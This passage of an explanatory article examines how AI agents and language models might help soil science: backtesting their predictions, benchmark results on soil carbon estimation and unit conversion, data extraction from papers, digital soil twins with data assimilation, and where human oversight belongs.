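Agents could help with the theoretical work. Baveye thinks many soil scientists lack the mathematics for mechanistic models, and agents can derive equations, write the code and calculate which measurements would distinguish two explanations. For the viruses, an agent might find that even a large change in their numbers would alter carbon loss too little to measure, which would save the cost of a survey. But Baveye also warns against leaving the mathematics to soil physicists whom their colleagues cannot follow,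 and the same objection applies to agents.

Agents could also make the problem worse. If an agent tests 1,000 irrelevant variables at the usual 5% significance threshold, about 50 will appear to affect soil carbon, and a language model can write a plausible explanation for each. Agents that learn from the literature may repeat its mistakes. Baveye's examples include the belief that biochar, a kind of charcoal, raises crop yields by itself, when in many cases the nutrients it initially contains may be responsible. An agent would have to question many positive results to propose that explanation.

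Whether agents find new soil knowledge will depend on how scientists use them. Scientists could require an agent to record a mechanism for each hypothesis, and a result that would refute it, before searching the data. Process-informed networks provide another safeguard where good equations exist. If agents only make it easier to search existing databases for correlations, they will add to the practice that Baveye criticises.

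### A backtest for soil carbon

A backtest could extend the proposed test on King and Sokol's experiment to many soil carbon studies and show whether agents predict results better than simpler methods. The agents would again need a model and papers from before 2025, and researchers would compare the agents' predictions with results published in 2025 and 2026. Many of these results would come from field trials that began years earlier, so researchers would not have to wait for a new trial.

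Each prediction would have to name the soil, the depth, the form of carbon, the condition that changes and the direction of the effect. For example, an agent might predict that in temperate clay soils already rich in mineral-associated carbon, five years of added straw will increase loose carbon but leave mineral-associated carbon unchanged. The researchers would publish all the predictions in a fixed file before opening the later papers.

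The same test should include predictions from several other sources:

- a single language model with the same papers and computing budget
- a program that looks for contradictions, as in Mao's study
- soil scientists who have not seen the later results
- a rule that always predicts the most common result

The last of these guards against an easy way to score well. If 70% of published comparisons report more carbon after a treatment, a system that always predicts an increase will be right 70% of the time.

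Soil scientists would score each prediction against the published measurements without knowing where the prediction came from. They would first score a practice set, and would have to rewrite the scoring rules if their kappa was as low as in Mao's study. A small trial can easily miss a real change, so the scorers might count a prediction of no effect as confirmed only if the trial's 95% confidence interval lies entirely within 2 tonnes of carbon per hectare of zero. They should also score some predictions against the wrong papers to measure how often they find support that isn't there.

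The number of predictions needed from each source depends on the difference the researchers want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, it is roughly:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The test needs about 50 predictions from each source to distinguish 15% from 39%, the figures for GPT-4.1 alone and the best method in Mao's study, and about 390 to distinguish 11% from 18%. Two years of soil carbon papers may not contain enough suitable results for 390 predictions, so the test could detect a large advantage for agents but would probably miss a modest one.

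A backtest also favours conventional ideas because it can only score predictions that someone has tested. An agent that proposed an unknown process would get no credit, even if it was right. Soil scientists would have to pick the most promising untested predictions and check them with stored samples or new experiments.

Researchers can test current models by recording the models' predictions before the results exist. Mao has already set 200 astronomy questions, with answers to be scored against papers from 2027 to 2030. Soil scientists could do the same for long-term trials due for resampling.

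## How well language models handle soil data

To score predictions about soil carbon, someone has to collect figures from many papers, convert them to the same units and compare them. Minasny and his colleagues expect agents to handle complex soil data. In *How Reliable Are Large Language Models for Soil Organic Carbon Assessment?*, an Australian benchmark study, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the language models that such agents run on. The models had to estimate the carbon concentration of paddocks, calculate carbon stocks with a given equation, and decide which of two paddocks contained more carbon.

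The team tested seven models, each with particular settings: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5. The team asked each model every question 20 times. Of the 145,040 planned responses, all but 29 were usable.

The models could not use a search engine, a calculator or code. The team switched reasoning off in five of them and chose the lowest available reasoning setting for Gemini and Grok. The results therefore show how well these models answer almost immediately and don't measure how well an agent does when it can run code and check its work.

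### Estimating carbon concentration

The 308 paddocks are in six Australian states. Their measured concentrations in the top 10 centimetres range from 1.1 to 93 grams per kilogram, with a median of 18. In one version of the task, the models received little more than the location and depth, while the other version added the land use in 2012, bulk density, stone content, total nitrogen, electrical conductivity and pH. The table gives the average absolute error in grams per kilogram.

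| Method | Location only | With soil measurements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.11 | 4.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.97 | 5.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.87 | 6.65 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.78 | 3.62 |
| Grok 4.6 | 10.02 | 3.82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.87 | 6.34 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 11.51 | 10.00 |
| Random forest | 14.29 | 3.13 |

The extra information reduced the models' errors by 13% to 62%. The nitrogen data probably helped a lot, because organic matter contains carbon and nitrogen in fairly stable proportions. If a soil has 2 grams of nitrogen per kilogram and 12 times as much carbon as nitrogen, it has 24 grams of carbon per kilogram. Cheng and colleagues added all the information at once, so their results can't show how much of the improvement came from estimating carbon this way.

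With the soil measurements, the random forest beat every language model. It had the advantage of learning from measured carbon in other paddocks, but a soil scientist with a few hundred local measurements has the same advantage. With location only, the forest did worse than predicting the median of its training data, which gave an error of 13.48. The team had tested it on regions from which it had no samples. The language models may have learned about those regions from their training text, and Cheng and colleagues cannot rule out that the models had seen data from these paddocks.

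The models also tended to underestimate the carbon in the most carbon-rich soils. Even Gemini's average error of 3.62 grams amounts to 4.7 tonnes per hectare in the top 10 centimetres of a stone-free soil with a bulk density of 1.3. That is more than the 4 tonnes the cover crop in the earlier trial example was expected to add, so such estimates cannot replace soil samples. They might still help find typing errors in a database, such as 93 entered as 9.3.

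Asking a language model the same question repeatedly is a poor way to check its answer, because a model can be consistent and still wrong. Mistral had the largest errors, yet for 171 of the 308 paddocks, at least the middle half of its 20 estimates were identical, even with the soil measurements.

### Calculating carbon stocks

For the second task, the team gave the models this equation:

S = C × BD × d × (1 − CF) × 0.1

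- S is the SOC stock in tonnes of carbon per hectare.
- C is the SOC concentration in grams per kilogram.
- BD is the bulk density of the whole soil, including stones, in grams per cubic centimetre.
- d is the thickness of the layer in centimetres.
- CF is the share of the soil's dry mass in coarse fragments, which are pieces of 2 millimetres or more. It runs from 0 to 1.

The factor 0.1 converts the result to tonnes of carbon per hectare. A layer of soil one centimetre thick has a volume of 100 cubic metres per hectare, so at a bulk density of 1 gram per cubic centimetre it weighs 100 tonnes. If each kilogram of soil contains 1 gram of carbon, the layer contains 0.1 tonnes of carbon.

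For a soil with C = 20, BD = 1.3, d = 10 and CF = 0.1:

S = 20 × 1.3 × 10 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 23.4 tonnes per hectare

The equation only works with these units. The next table shows the result for the same soil if someone changes one unit and forgets to convert the value.

| Changed unit | Number used | Result | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration in percent | 2 instead of 20 | 2.34 t/ha | 10 times too low |
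| Bulk density in kilograms per cubic metre | 1,300 instead of 1.3 | 23,400 t/ha | 1,000 times too high |
| Thickness in metres | 0.1 instead of 10 | 0.234 t/ha | 100 times too low |
| Stock in kilograms per square metre | 23.4 reported instead of 2.34 | 23.4 kg/m² | 10 times too high |

The figure of 23,400 tonnes is obviously wrong, because the whole layer weighs only 1,300 tonnes per hectare. The figure of 2.34 tonnes is more dangerous because it would be normal for a very poor soil.

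Cheng and colleagues invented 30 soil layers and wrote four versions of each, with or without stones and with either the equation's own units or one unit changed. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 2% of the true stock.

| Configuration | All questions | Equation's units | One unit changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.0% | 97.9% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.2% | 89.0% | 67.4% |
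| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.7% | 99.3% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.0% | 100.0% | 78.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.2% | 99.9% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.1% | 90.2% | 62.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 38.9% | 39.7% | 38.1% |

Six configurations lost about 22 to 45 percentage points of accuracy when a unit changed but the amount of carbon stayed the same. Mistral lost little because it was already wrong most of the time, especially when the soil contained stones. Gemini and Grok, which could reason a little, still lost 22 and 33 points respectively.

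The variation between repeated answers suggests that the models often skipped the unit conversion, with the same model converting in some runs and not in others. Cheng and colleagues measured the spread of the middle half of the 20 answers as a percentage of the correct stock. A mix of correct answers and answers ten times too high gives a spread of 900%, and a mix of correct answers and answers a thousand times too high gives 99,900%. The largest spreads for a single question were almost exactly 900% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 99,900% for Claude. Gemini's was 90% and Grok's was 99%, which fit mixes of correct answers with answers 10 and 100 times too low, respectively.

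*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside soil science. A Mistral model got 301 of 1,000 unit questions wrong, and 265 of the wrong answers were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. Experiments by Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, suggest a possible explanation, which is that models judge the number and the unit separately instead of first converting both quantities to one scale. This could easily mislead a model that compares 1.9% carbon with 18 grams per kilogram, because 1.9% is the higher concentration but has the smaller number.

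In a team of agents, one agent can build on another's unit error. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), researchers planted unit errors in a chain of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large were largely unaffected, but other models often continued with the error without mentioning it. Many of the questions did not specify a unit for the answer, which makes these results less certain.

Some mistakes would pass even a careful unit check. CF is a share of mass, but a surveyor may record stones by volume, and both figures are percentages. Stones are denser than soil, so the stones that make up 10% of the mass in the example take up only about 5% of the volume. Using 0.05 for CF gives 24.7 tonnes, about 6% too much. The carbon concentration also has to refer to the fine soil alone. If the laboratory reported carbon per kilogram of whole soil, the equation would subtract the stones twice.

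### Comparing two paddocks

In the third task, the models received the soil measurements for two paddocks and chose the one with more carbon. Across 300 random pairs, they were right 90.5% to 94.6% of the time. Most of these pairs were easy, however. The team treated two concentrations as clearly different if:

|C₁ − C₂| ≥ 2 × √((0.1 × C₁)² + (0.1 × C₂)²)

The rule for calling two concentrations clearly different assumes a 10% error in each, a convention rather than a measurement of the real sampling error in the field. By this rule, 20 and 27 grams per kilogram are clearly different, but 20 and 26 are not. The models were right for 97.0% to 99.6% of the 248 clearly different pairs but only 59.1% to 70.9% of the 52 close ones, where random guessing would get 50%.

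Close pairs matter more in practice because farmers usually want to compare neighbouring fields, which are harder to tell apart than a rich Tasmanian pasture and a poor Queensland paddock. The test also doesn't compare the models' scores with those of a simple rule, such as always choosing the paddock with more nitrogen, so it is unclear how much soil knowledge the high scores required.

The order of the paddocks affected some answers. Mistral was right 98.7% of the time when the richer paddock came first and 82.2% when it came second. A user can ask the question in both orders and treat the pair as undecided if the answers differ.

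### Agents that run code

An agent with a code interpreter can do the arithmetic in code. In kilograms and metres, the stock in the example is 0.02 × 1,300 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.34 kilograms per square metre, or 23.4 tonnes per hectare. A program that stores a unit with every number can convert units automatically. The agent still has to read the right unit from the source, because the program cannot detect a wrong one.

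In *AgriWorld*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a Python environment for farm data. It has tools for working with field boundaries, satellite images, soil maps, weather records and crop simulations, and it stores units and map coordinates with the results. An AI agent writes code, runs it, reads the output and revises the code, for up to 20 steps.

In one comparison, a model that answered from text alone was right 21.9% of the time. Running code once raised this to 48.2%, and revising the code raised it to 57.6%. Zhang and colleagues give 73.8% for the full system elsewhere, without explaining the difference. One of the higher figures comes from multiple-choice questions in a test that covers animals, plants, aquatic life and herbs. Code helped most with what-if questions, such as how less irrigation would affect a crop. The success rate on these questions rose from 14.5% with text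 alone to 43.8% with one run and 71.4% with revisions.

The gain from running code is large enough to be convincing. The gain from revision is harder to judge, because the checker that gives the agent feedback also compares the agent's answer with the reference answer, and the agent stops once the checker accepts it. A soil scientist with a new question has no reference answer, so the agent would have to rely on error messages and plausibility checks. These would catch a misspelled column name, which stops the program, but could miss a bulk density in the wrong unit, which may produce a believable stock estimate.

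These results do not show how an agent with code would do on the Australian stock questions. Testing this would be easy, since the stock task cost only about $30 for all seven configurations.

### Extracting data from papers

Agents that review the soil literature also have to find the right papers and copy the right numbers. Gautam, Caragea and colleagues (2026) tested the first step in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Scalable Development of Open Scientific Databases*, using three small, older models on searches about crops and nitrogen. In 11 of 12 tests, the models kept more than 90% of the papers that the search had found and experts had identified as relevant.

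The models also kept most of the irrelevant papers. In the search on maize, the model Phi-2 accepted 62,460 of 63,056 papers, and a filter that accepts everything will keep all the relevant ones. For a search on drone images, the reported number of accepted papers exceeds the number found. The searches had missed 70 of the 179 papers the experts considered relevant, although some of the 70 were present under slightly different titles.

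Leitão and colleagues used a language model to extract information from abstracts about how soil animals respond to farming practices, according to the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Rapid evidence mapping of soil fauna responses to agricultural management* (2026). The institute's announcement gives no accuracy figures. Abstracts can show which practices researchers have studied, but they rarely contain the depths and bulk densities needed to calculate a carbon stock.

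Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?*, tested the extraction of data from full papers. They used 90 papers on intercropping, in which farmers grow two crops together, and compared the results with a dataset that researchers had compiled by hand. Six models had to find up to 42 items for each experimental comparison, such as sowing dates, fertiliser and yields. Each model worked with a single prompt, in two fixed steps, and as a multi-agent system. The team scored them with this formula:

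score = 2SFC / (SF + C)

S measures how closely the model's values match the human ones. F is the share of the model's values that have a human counterpart, and C is the share of human values that the model found. If S is 0.7, F is 0.8 and C is 0.6, for example, the score is 0.58.

A single prompt achieved the best average score, 0.577. It beat the multi-agent system with all six models, partly because the agents more often produced no usable output. On papers where all three methods produced data, the single prompt still scored best with four of the six models. The agents sometimes carried early mistakes into later steps. In one case, they extracted 15 records from a paper that contained two.

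Lu and colleagues then repeated the original statistical analysis with the extracted data. The human dataset shows that intercropping uses land more efficiently when the two crops' growing seasons overlap less. With the single prompt, all six models' data showed an effect in the same direction but mostly overestimated its size. A soil scientist could use data of this quality to see whether a practice tends to raise carbon, but not to calculate how many tonnes it adds.

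Other models and simpler facts give better results. *Automating data extraction in meta-research* reports accuracies of 79.6% to 91.3% for five models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.2, on 43 psychology papers. The models did best with facts that the papers state outright. Hodgson et al. (2026) found 65% average agreement between a language model system and human reviewers in a study of 80 papers on coastal wetland restoration.

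Papers on soil carbon are probably closer to the intercropping case, because one paper may cover several sites, depths, years and treatments. They also use similar terms for different quantities. Organic matter is roughly 58% carbon, so a soil with 3.4% organic matter has about 2% organic carbon. An agent that copies 3.4 into the carbon column overestimates the carbon stock by about 70%.

### Which tasks to delegate

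Soil scientists can delegate stock calculations if the agent uses a fixed program tested on known cases, such as the 23.4-tonne example above. Cheng and colleagues recommend recalculating every stock this way and recording the depth, bulk density and treatment of stones. The program should reject impossible results, such as more carbon than soil. A person also needs to compare the units with the original source, because a tenfold error can look plausible.

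Agents can also prepare a first draft of a dataset. For each number, they should save the page, the original wording and the unit, so that a scientist can check it quickly. If the scientist checks n randomly chosen values and finds no errors, the true error rate is, with 95% confidence, below about:

3 / n

If 60 checked values are all correct, the error rate is likely below about 5%, and it takes 300 correct values to show that it is likely below 1%. That level of accuracy may be good enough for an overview of the literature, but a person should check every value used to estimate how much carbon a practice stores.

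Checking extracted values cannot reveal what the agent left out. The scientist should also read a few papers in full to count the missing records, and check a random sample of the papers the agent rejected. If the agent rejected few papers, it has not saved much work.

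## Testing climate adaptation in digital soil twins

Minasny and his colleagues also want agents to help build digital soil twins, which are models of particular soils that researchers keep correcting with measurements. They propose testing ways of adapting to climate change on a computer before anyone tries them in a field. They also hope land managers will detect nutrient loss, water stress, compaction and erosion earlier.

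Other groups have similar plans. *Soil health forecasting* (Rasche, Mkuhlani and Vanlauwe, 2026) argues that current monitoring gives little guidance on how a soil will respond to management over time, and suggests adding forecasts for alternative practices. Foodservice Footprint's *AI deployed to map Europe’s soil health* describes a European map that its makers call "a prototype digital-earth-twin". The map is meant to let users test farming practices and climate scenarios.

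### How a twin works

An ordinary soil model runs from its starting values to the end without taking in new field data. In a digital twin, field data adjust the model and the model predicts conditions in the field, as van der Meij and Finke (2026) explain in *Modelling long-term soil organic carbon sequestration under varying environmental drivers*. *Monitoring and Modeling the Soil-Plant System Toward Understanding Soil Health*, by Zeng, Verhoef and colleagues, proposes building a twin from process-based models, satellite data, machine learning constrained by physical laws, and data assimilation, the technical name for adjusting the model with field data.

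Scientists express soil moisture as the share of the soil's volume that is water. If a moisture probe in the top 30 centimetres of a field reads 0.25, that layer holds 75 millimetres of water, measured in the same unit as rainfall.

The probe records an electrical signal, which software has to convert into moisture. In *DigitalPedon*, an open-source framework for twins of soil profiles, Youssef and Badreldin list this conversion among the gaps they want to close. Some probes give water as a percentage of the pore space, so the software also needs the soil's bulk density. At 1.3 grams per cubic centimetre, pores take up about 51% of a typical mineral soil, so a reading of 61% means that water takes up about 31% of the soil's volume. If the true bulk density is 1.45, the same reading means only 28%, and taking more readings will not remove the error.

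Meanwhile the model makes its own forecast by adding up the water:

water today = water yesterday + rain + irrigation − evaporation and plant use − drainage

If the layer held 79 millimetres yesterday, no rain fell and the crop used 4 millimetres, it now holds 75, a moisture of 0.25. The probe reads 0.31. To combine the two, the twin needs to know how far to trust each of them. Suppose the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.03 and the reading one of 0.02. The weight on the difference between them is:

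w = 0.03² / (0.03² + 0.02²) = 0.69

The corrected estimate is then:

0.25 + 0.69 × (0.31 − 0.25) = 0.29

The estimate is closer to the reading because the reading is more precise. The correction adds about 12 millimetres of water, perhaps from a shower that the rain gauge missed. This calculation is the simplest case of the Kalman filter, which *Digital Twin AI* (2026) describes as the optimal linear method when errors follow a bell curve. Variants exist for nonlinear systems, such as a soil that drains much faster when wet.

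The corrected estimate has a standard deviation of 0.017, lower than that of either source. If each day's forecast adds an independent error of 0.01, the standard deviation rises back to about 0.03 after a week without readings.

The filter also assumes that neither source is consistently wrong. A probe that reads 0.05 too high would raise this estimate by about 0.035, but the uncertainty reported by the twin would stay the same. A long run of corrections in the same direction is one sign of such an error. An agent could watch for that and ask someone to check the probe.

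Once the twin has a good estimate of current conditions, a user can copy it and change one thing in the copy. Suppose the crop uses 4 millimetres of water a day and begins to suffer when the layer holds less than 60. Starting from the corrected 87 millimetres, the farmer has nearly seven days before irrigation becomes urgent, compared with less than four under the uncorrected forecast. The user could then run one copy with irrigation today and another with irrigation on Friday, or run both through a summer with less rain. Many runs take a lot of computing, which is one reason ITC's *Soil-Plant Digital Twin*, a project description from the University of Twente, includes machine learning that approximates the full soil-plant model.

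A twin represents only the processes in its model. Van der Meij and Finke worked with SoilGen, which calculates 109 soil variables for every year and depth, but concluded that such models cannot be twins of a whole soil. They recommend "topical" twins for particular processes or properties. A twin of soil water is therefore a realistic aim, but it will not show changes in soil fungi.

### Early warnings

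A twin is best suited to water stress, because a moisture probe measures the relevant quantity directly and the forecast only has to be accurate a few days ahead. For the other three problems, a twin would mostly warn of dangerous conditions, since the probe does not measure the damage.

Heavy machines compact soil most easily when it is wet, so a farmer can use a moisture forecast to decide which days to keep the tractor off the field. Draining water also carries away nitrate, a form of nitrogen that plants use. If 50 millimetres of water drain away with 10 milligrams of nitrate nitrogen per litre, the field loses 5 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare. To estimate this loss, someone has to measure the nitrate concentration and combine it with the drainage that the twin calculates.

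Erosion is harder to detect. Van der Meij and Finke's simulations include an erosion rate of half a millimetre a year, which removes about 6.5 tonnes of soil per hectare annually at a bulk density of 1.3 tonnes per cubic metre. A moisture probe would not register that loss. A twin that included the slope and plant cover could still warn that heavy rain is about to fall on a bare, saturated slope.

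### The Tasmanian moisture map

The University of Sydney already runs a system that does part of this work. *Mapping near-real-time soil moisture dynamics over Tasmania with transfer learning* (Widyastuti, Padarian and colleagues, including Minasny, 2025) describes how it estimates soil moisture across Tasmania every day. The map uses squares 80 metres across and covers two depths, 0 to 30 centimetres and 30 to 60 centimetres. AZoLifeSciences' *How a Graduate Student Delivered a Real-Time Soil Moisture Map* gives the resolution as 80 square metres, but each square covers 6,400 square metres.

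The main input is a global moisture product that combines satellite measurements with a land model and divides the land into squares about nine kilometres across. It arrives three days late, so the system uses values from four to seven days earlier and adds the rainfall of the current day and the previous three. Maps of temperature, elevation, land cover and soil properties supply finer detail. A neural network trained on records from 39 stations with moisture probes combines these inputs.

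The team tested the network by leaving out one station at a time and predicting its moisture with a network trained on the others. The average absolute error was 0.07 in both layers, and the correlation with the measurements was 0.77 in the upper layer and 0.69 in the lower one. The satellite product alone had an error of 0.09 near the surface and, at the median station, a correlation of 0.77. The network thus seems to have improved estimates of the amount of moisture and their spatial detail more than their timing.

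In a 30-centimetre layer, an error of 0.07 is 21 millimetres of water, or five days of use by the crop in the example above. The map alone is therefore not accurate enough for a farmer to choose an irrigation day. It is better suited to showing that a district is drying out. According to AZoLifeSciences, Tasmania's environment department uses it to follow areas as they move into and out of drought, and the department's fire managers are looking at whether it can help them plan controlled burns.

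The accuracy also depends on the season. In summer the average correlation was 0.67 in the upper layer and 0.72 in the lower one, but in spring it was below 0.1 in both. Many farmers need to know in spring whether a field is dry enough for machinery.

The map is only a partial twin. The published method uses the probe readings to train and test the network, but not to correct a running forecast. The map also cannot show what would happen if a farmer irrigated. Widyastuti and colleagues suggest adding process-based models, which would make forecasts possible.

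### Why carbon is harder than moisture

The Tasmanian probes take a reading every 15 minutes, or about 350,000 in ten years. In that time, a laboratory might measure a field's carbon two or three times. A carbon twin therefore runs on its equations alone for years between measurements, and the measurements that correct it are uncertain because carbon varies so much within a field.

The rule of thumb for the size of a field trial also works for two surveys of the same field. With its factor of 16 made more exact, it gives the number of samples per survey:

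n ≈ 15.68 × (σ / δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between samples and δ is the change in the average stock. As before, this number gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the 5% significance level.

Detecting a change of 2 tonnes per hectare takes about 251 independent samples in each survey if the standard deviation is 8 tonnes per hectare, and detecting a change of 1 tonne takes about 1,004. If a cover crop adds 0.4 tonnes a year, the farmer has to wait five years for the 2-tonne change before doing the second survey. At an assumed $30 per sample, the two surveys cost about $15,000, which is a lot for one field.

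Returning to the same spots helps, because a spot that was rich in carbon five years ago is usually still rich. If the correlation between the old and new values is 0.8, the number of spots needed falls by 80%, to about 50. The second hole cannot be in exactly the same place as the first, though, and the correlation drops where carbon varies over a few metres. Tian and colleagues had this problem with the European surveys.

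A twin can give a precise-looking answer from far fewer samples, but much of the precision then comes from the model. Suppose the model forecasts a gain of 2 tonnes with a standard deviation of 1, while the change measured between two surveys of 20 samples each is a loss of 1 tonne, with a standard error of about 2.5. The filter gives the difference between measurement and forecast a weight of only 0.14 and reports a gain of 1.6 tonnes. If the model's uncertainty is right, this is the best estimate. If the model is overconfident, the twin has turned a measured loss into a reported gain, and a company that pays farmers for stored carbon would be paying for a gain that came from the forecast.

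*Towards a farm-scale digital twin for carbon farming* (Brogi, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a carbon twin of 14 fields on a farm in western Germany. One of the five researchers works for the agrochemical company Bayer. The model combines water flow, crop growth and the carbon pools of RothC, and the farmer supplied the crop rotations, sowing dates and applications of mushroom compost. It simulates 5 to 16 years, depending on the field.

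They report that the simulations matched the measurements well, but give no error figures. They took 164 samples at 56 locations in ten fields, which is five or six locations per field. With the standard deviation of 8 tonnes used above, the average of a field would have a standard error of more than 3 tonnes. A good match at that precision is much stronger evidence for the simulated amount of carbon in the field than for the simulated trend. The twin also estimates how fast carbon would decline if the farmer stopped the present practices, and ranks leaving crop residues on the field as the most important of them. These results are plausible and useful to the farmer, but they depend on RothC being accurate under conditions that the fields have not experienced.

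### New places and new climates

Adaptation means preparing for conditions that a field has not yet had. The Tasmanian study shows how badly a model can perform in a new place, even within one country. The researchers trained two kinds of neural network, one with a memory for sequences, and tested each at the Tasmanian stations. The table gives the average absolute error and the correlation.

| Training data | Simple network | Network with memory |
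|---|---|---|
| Mainland-dominated Australian data | 0.10, 0.49 | 0.12, 0.48 |
| Tasmanian data only | 0.12, 0.43 | 0.13, 0.26 |
| Australian data, then Tasmanian data | 0.08, 0.62 | 0.07, 0.73 |

Although the Australian data contained 51,411 observations, five times as many as the Tasmanian data, the network needed local examples to use what it had learned from them, and nobody can collect such examples from the climate of 2060.

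The network failed in western Tasmania, where there are no stations and the peat soils have more than 20% organic carbon, above the training data's maximum of 15%. It predicted moisture near 1 at the surface, which would be almost pure water, and near 0 in the layer below. A person can spot that mistake at once, but a prediction that is wrong by 0.1 in a future drought would look reasonable.

Process-based models should transfer better to new places, because the same laws govern water and carbon everywhere, but their parameters come from particular places and different models give different results. In a 2024 study, Wang, Abramowitz and colleagues found significant disparities between models' estimates of Australian soil carbon and warned against basing land management on a single approach, according to a summary listed with *On soil health and the pivotal role of sensing* (Hu, Cross and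 colleagues, 2026).

One remedy is to combine models. Gautam, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble agroecosystem modeling enhances predictions of crop yields and soil carbon*, used three models of crops and soil to predict yields and carbon changes across the United States. The combination was more accurate and consistent than the individual models. How much averaging helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If each of three models has an error with a standard deviation of σ, and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of their average is:

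σ × √((1 + 2ρ) / 3)

If each model's error has a standard deviation of 6 tonnes per hectare, their average has a typical error of 3.5 tonnes when the errors are independent, but 5.4 tonnes when the correlation between them is 0.7. The correlation could well be high in a hotter climate, because many models adjust decay rates for temperature in similar ways. The American result is good evidence for using several models under present conditions. Researchers could test the models for future conditions by calibrating them on cool, wet years and checking how well they predict the hottest and driest years on record.

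That test also needs data from hot and dry places. In *What can artificial intelligence do for soil health in agriculture*, Schweng and colleagues found that soil datasets under-represent tropical, arid, mild continental and polar tundra climates. Farms that are already arid are the best guide to farms that are about to become arid, but they are among those with too little data. Sampling them would probably improve adaptation models more than taking another thousand samples from well-studied regions.

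Soil microbes are another gap, because their response to warming could change the decay rates in every carbon model. Researchers have begun to use machine learning on soil DNA data to predict yields, plant disease and nutrient cycling. Balkrishna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) reviewed this work in *Artificial intelligence in soil microbiome-driven agriculture* and found that microbial signals transfer poorly from one farming region to another. Most studies test their models on held-out parts of the same dataset instead of on independent sites.

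The DNA data are also hard to interpret. Some of the DNA comes from dead cells, and the presence of a gene does not show that a microbe is using it. Common sequencing methods give only relative abundances. If a bacterial species makes up 10 of every 100 cells and a drought kills 50 of the others, its share doubles to 20% even though it has not grown. A model could easily misclassify it as a species that thrives in drought.

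Few studies compare models that use microbial data with models that use only soil chemistry and climate. Balkrishna and colleagues therefore consider it unclear whether microbial data improve predictions, since microbes themselves respond to acidity and moisture. A simple test would be to predict carbon loss at unfamiliar sites from temperature, moisture, acidity and carbon content, then add microbial DNA data and see whether the error falls. Until someone runs this test, there is little reason to include microbial data in a twin that farmers will rely on.

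### Which decisions a simulation can inform

A simulation can directly guide irrigation and machinery timing if the field has a working probe. The forecast covers a few days, so the farmer soon sees whether it was right, and a mistake does little harm.

A twin can also narrow down what to try in the field. Cover crops, for example, add carbon to the soil but use water that the next crop may need. A twin could run 30 years of past weather with different dates for killing the cover crop, then repeat the runs with less rain and higher temperatures. Suppose the next crop starts short of water in 5 of the 30 past years and 12 of the 30 warmer, drier ones if the cover crop is killed in late April, but in only 3 and 6 if it is killed in early April. The farmer would have a good reason to try the earlier date, and a probe would show in the first spring whether it saves water.

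Comparing options within one model cancels some of the model's errors. If the twin overestimates moisture by 0.03 for both dates, the difference in moisture between them is still correct. But the number of years in which the crop runs short of water may be wrong, because that depends on when moisture falls below a fixed level.

Simulating soil carbon is more useful for designing a trial than for replacing one. In the one-pool model used earlier, a soil with 50 tonnes of carbon and a decay rate of 0.04 needs 2 tonnes of new carbon a year to stay at that level. If warming raises the rate to 0.045, it needs 2.25 tonnes, and at 0.06 it needs 3. A cover crop that supplies an extra half tonne a year would provide twice the additional carbon needed in the milder case, but only half in the more severe one. More runs of the same model cannot show which case is right, so researchers need to measure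 how decay responds to temperature before they recommend the crop as an adaptation.

The twin can also help choose the trial site. If it predicts a gain of 4 tonnes on one soil and 1 tonne on another, a trial on the first needs about 63 samples per survey and a trial on the second about 1,004. Even if the prediction is only roughly right, starting with the first soil is sensible.

Simulated results are least reliable when an assumption determines the size of the effect. Van der Meij and Finke simulated spreading 25 tonnes of crushed rock per hectare to help soil retain carbon. The minerals goethite and montmorillonite had some effect, and calcite had a temporary one. But their model assumes that each mechanism that protects carbon, such as binding to clay, can slow decay by at most 20%, a limit they describe as loosely based on early research. The simulation can therefore help researchers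 choose which mineral to test first, but it is a poor guide to how much carbon a farmer would gain.

Agents would make it easy to simulate many practices, but the one with the best result may owe its lead to model error. Suppose an agent tries 20 practices that all have the same true effect, and the model's error for each is independent with a standard deviation of 1 tonne per hectare. The practice with the best result will look about 1.9 tonnes per hectare better than it is. Running the leading candidates in a second, differently built model would catch some of these errors before anyone plants a trial.

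Decisions that are hard to reverse need field evidence first. Draining a peatland is one such decision, because lost peat takes centuries to form again and the Tasmanian network failed on this kind of soil. Payments for stored carbon also need physical soil samples, because the farmer and the buyer would not notice an error in the twin for years.

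## What human oversight would have to do

Minasny and his colleagues want a person to decide when an agent's hypothesis or simulation is good enough to act on. They consider human oversight essential and want AI to add to scientists' abilities instead of replacing them. They also ask for fair access to the tools, attention to the cost of computing, and human knowledge that keeps pace with what the agents produce. FoodIngredientsFirst lists the remaining problems as data quality, creativity, interpretability and the risk of errors when nobody supervises.

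The article's abstract nevertheless calls the agents "autonomous". A system can be autonomous and supervised if it works alone between set checkpoints. *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (2025) sorts research systems by their degree of human oversight, from those that run alone from start to finish to those in which experts step in at defined checkpoints. The proposal's conditions call for checkpoints, but their usefulness depends heavily on where they are placed. A scientist who reads only the final report on the ploughing trial will not see that an agent dismissed the unequal soil masses three steps earlier, while one who approves every search and every line of code will save no time.

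Fair access matters for oversight too. If only wealthy laboratories can run a system, nobody else can repeat its analysis and find the mistakes.

### Vision and execution

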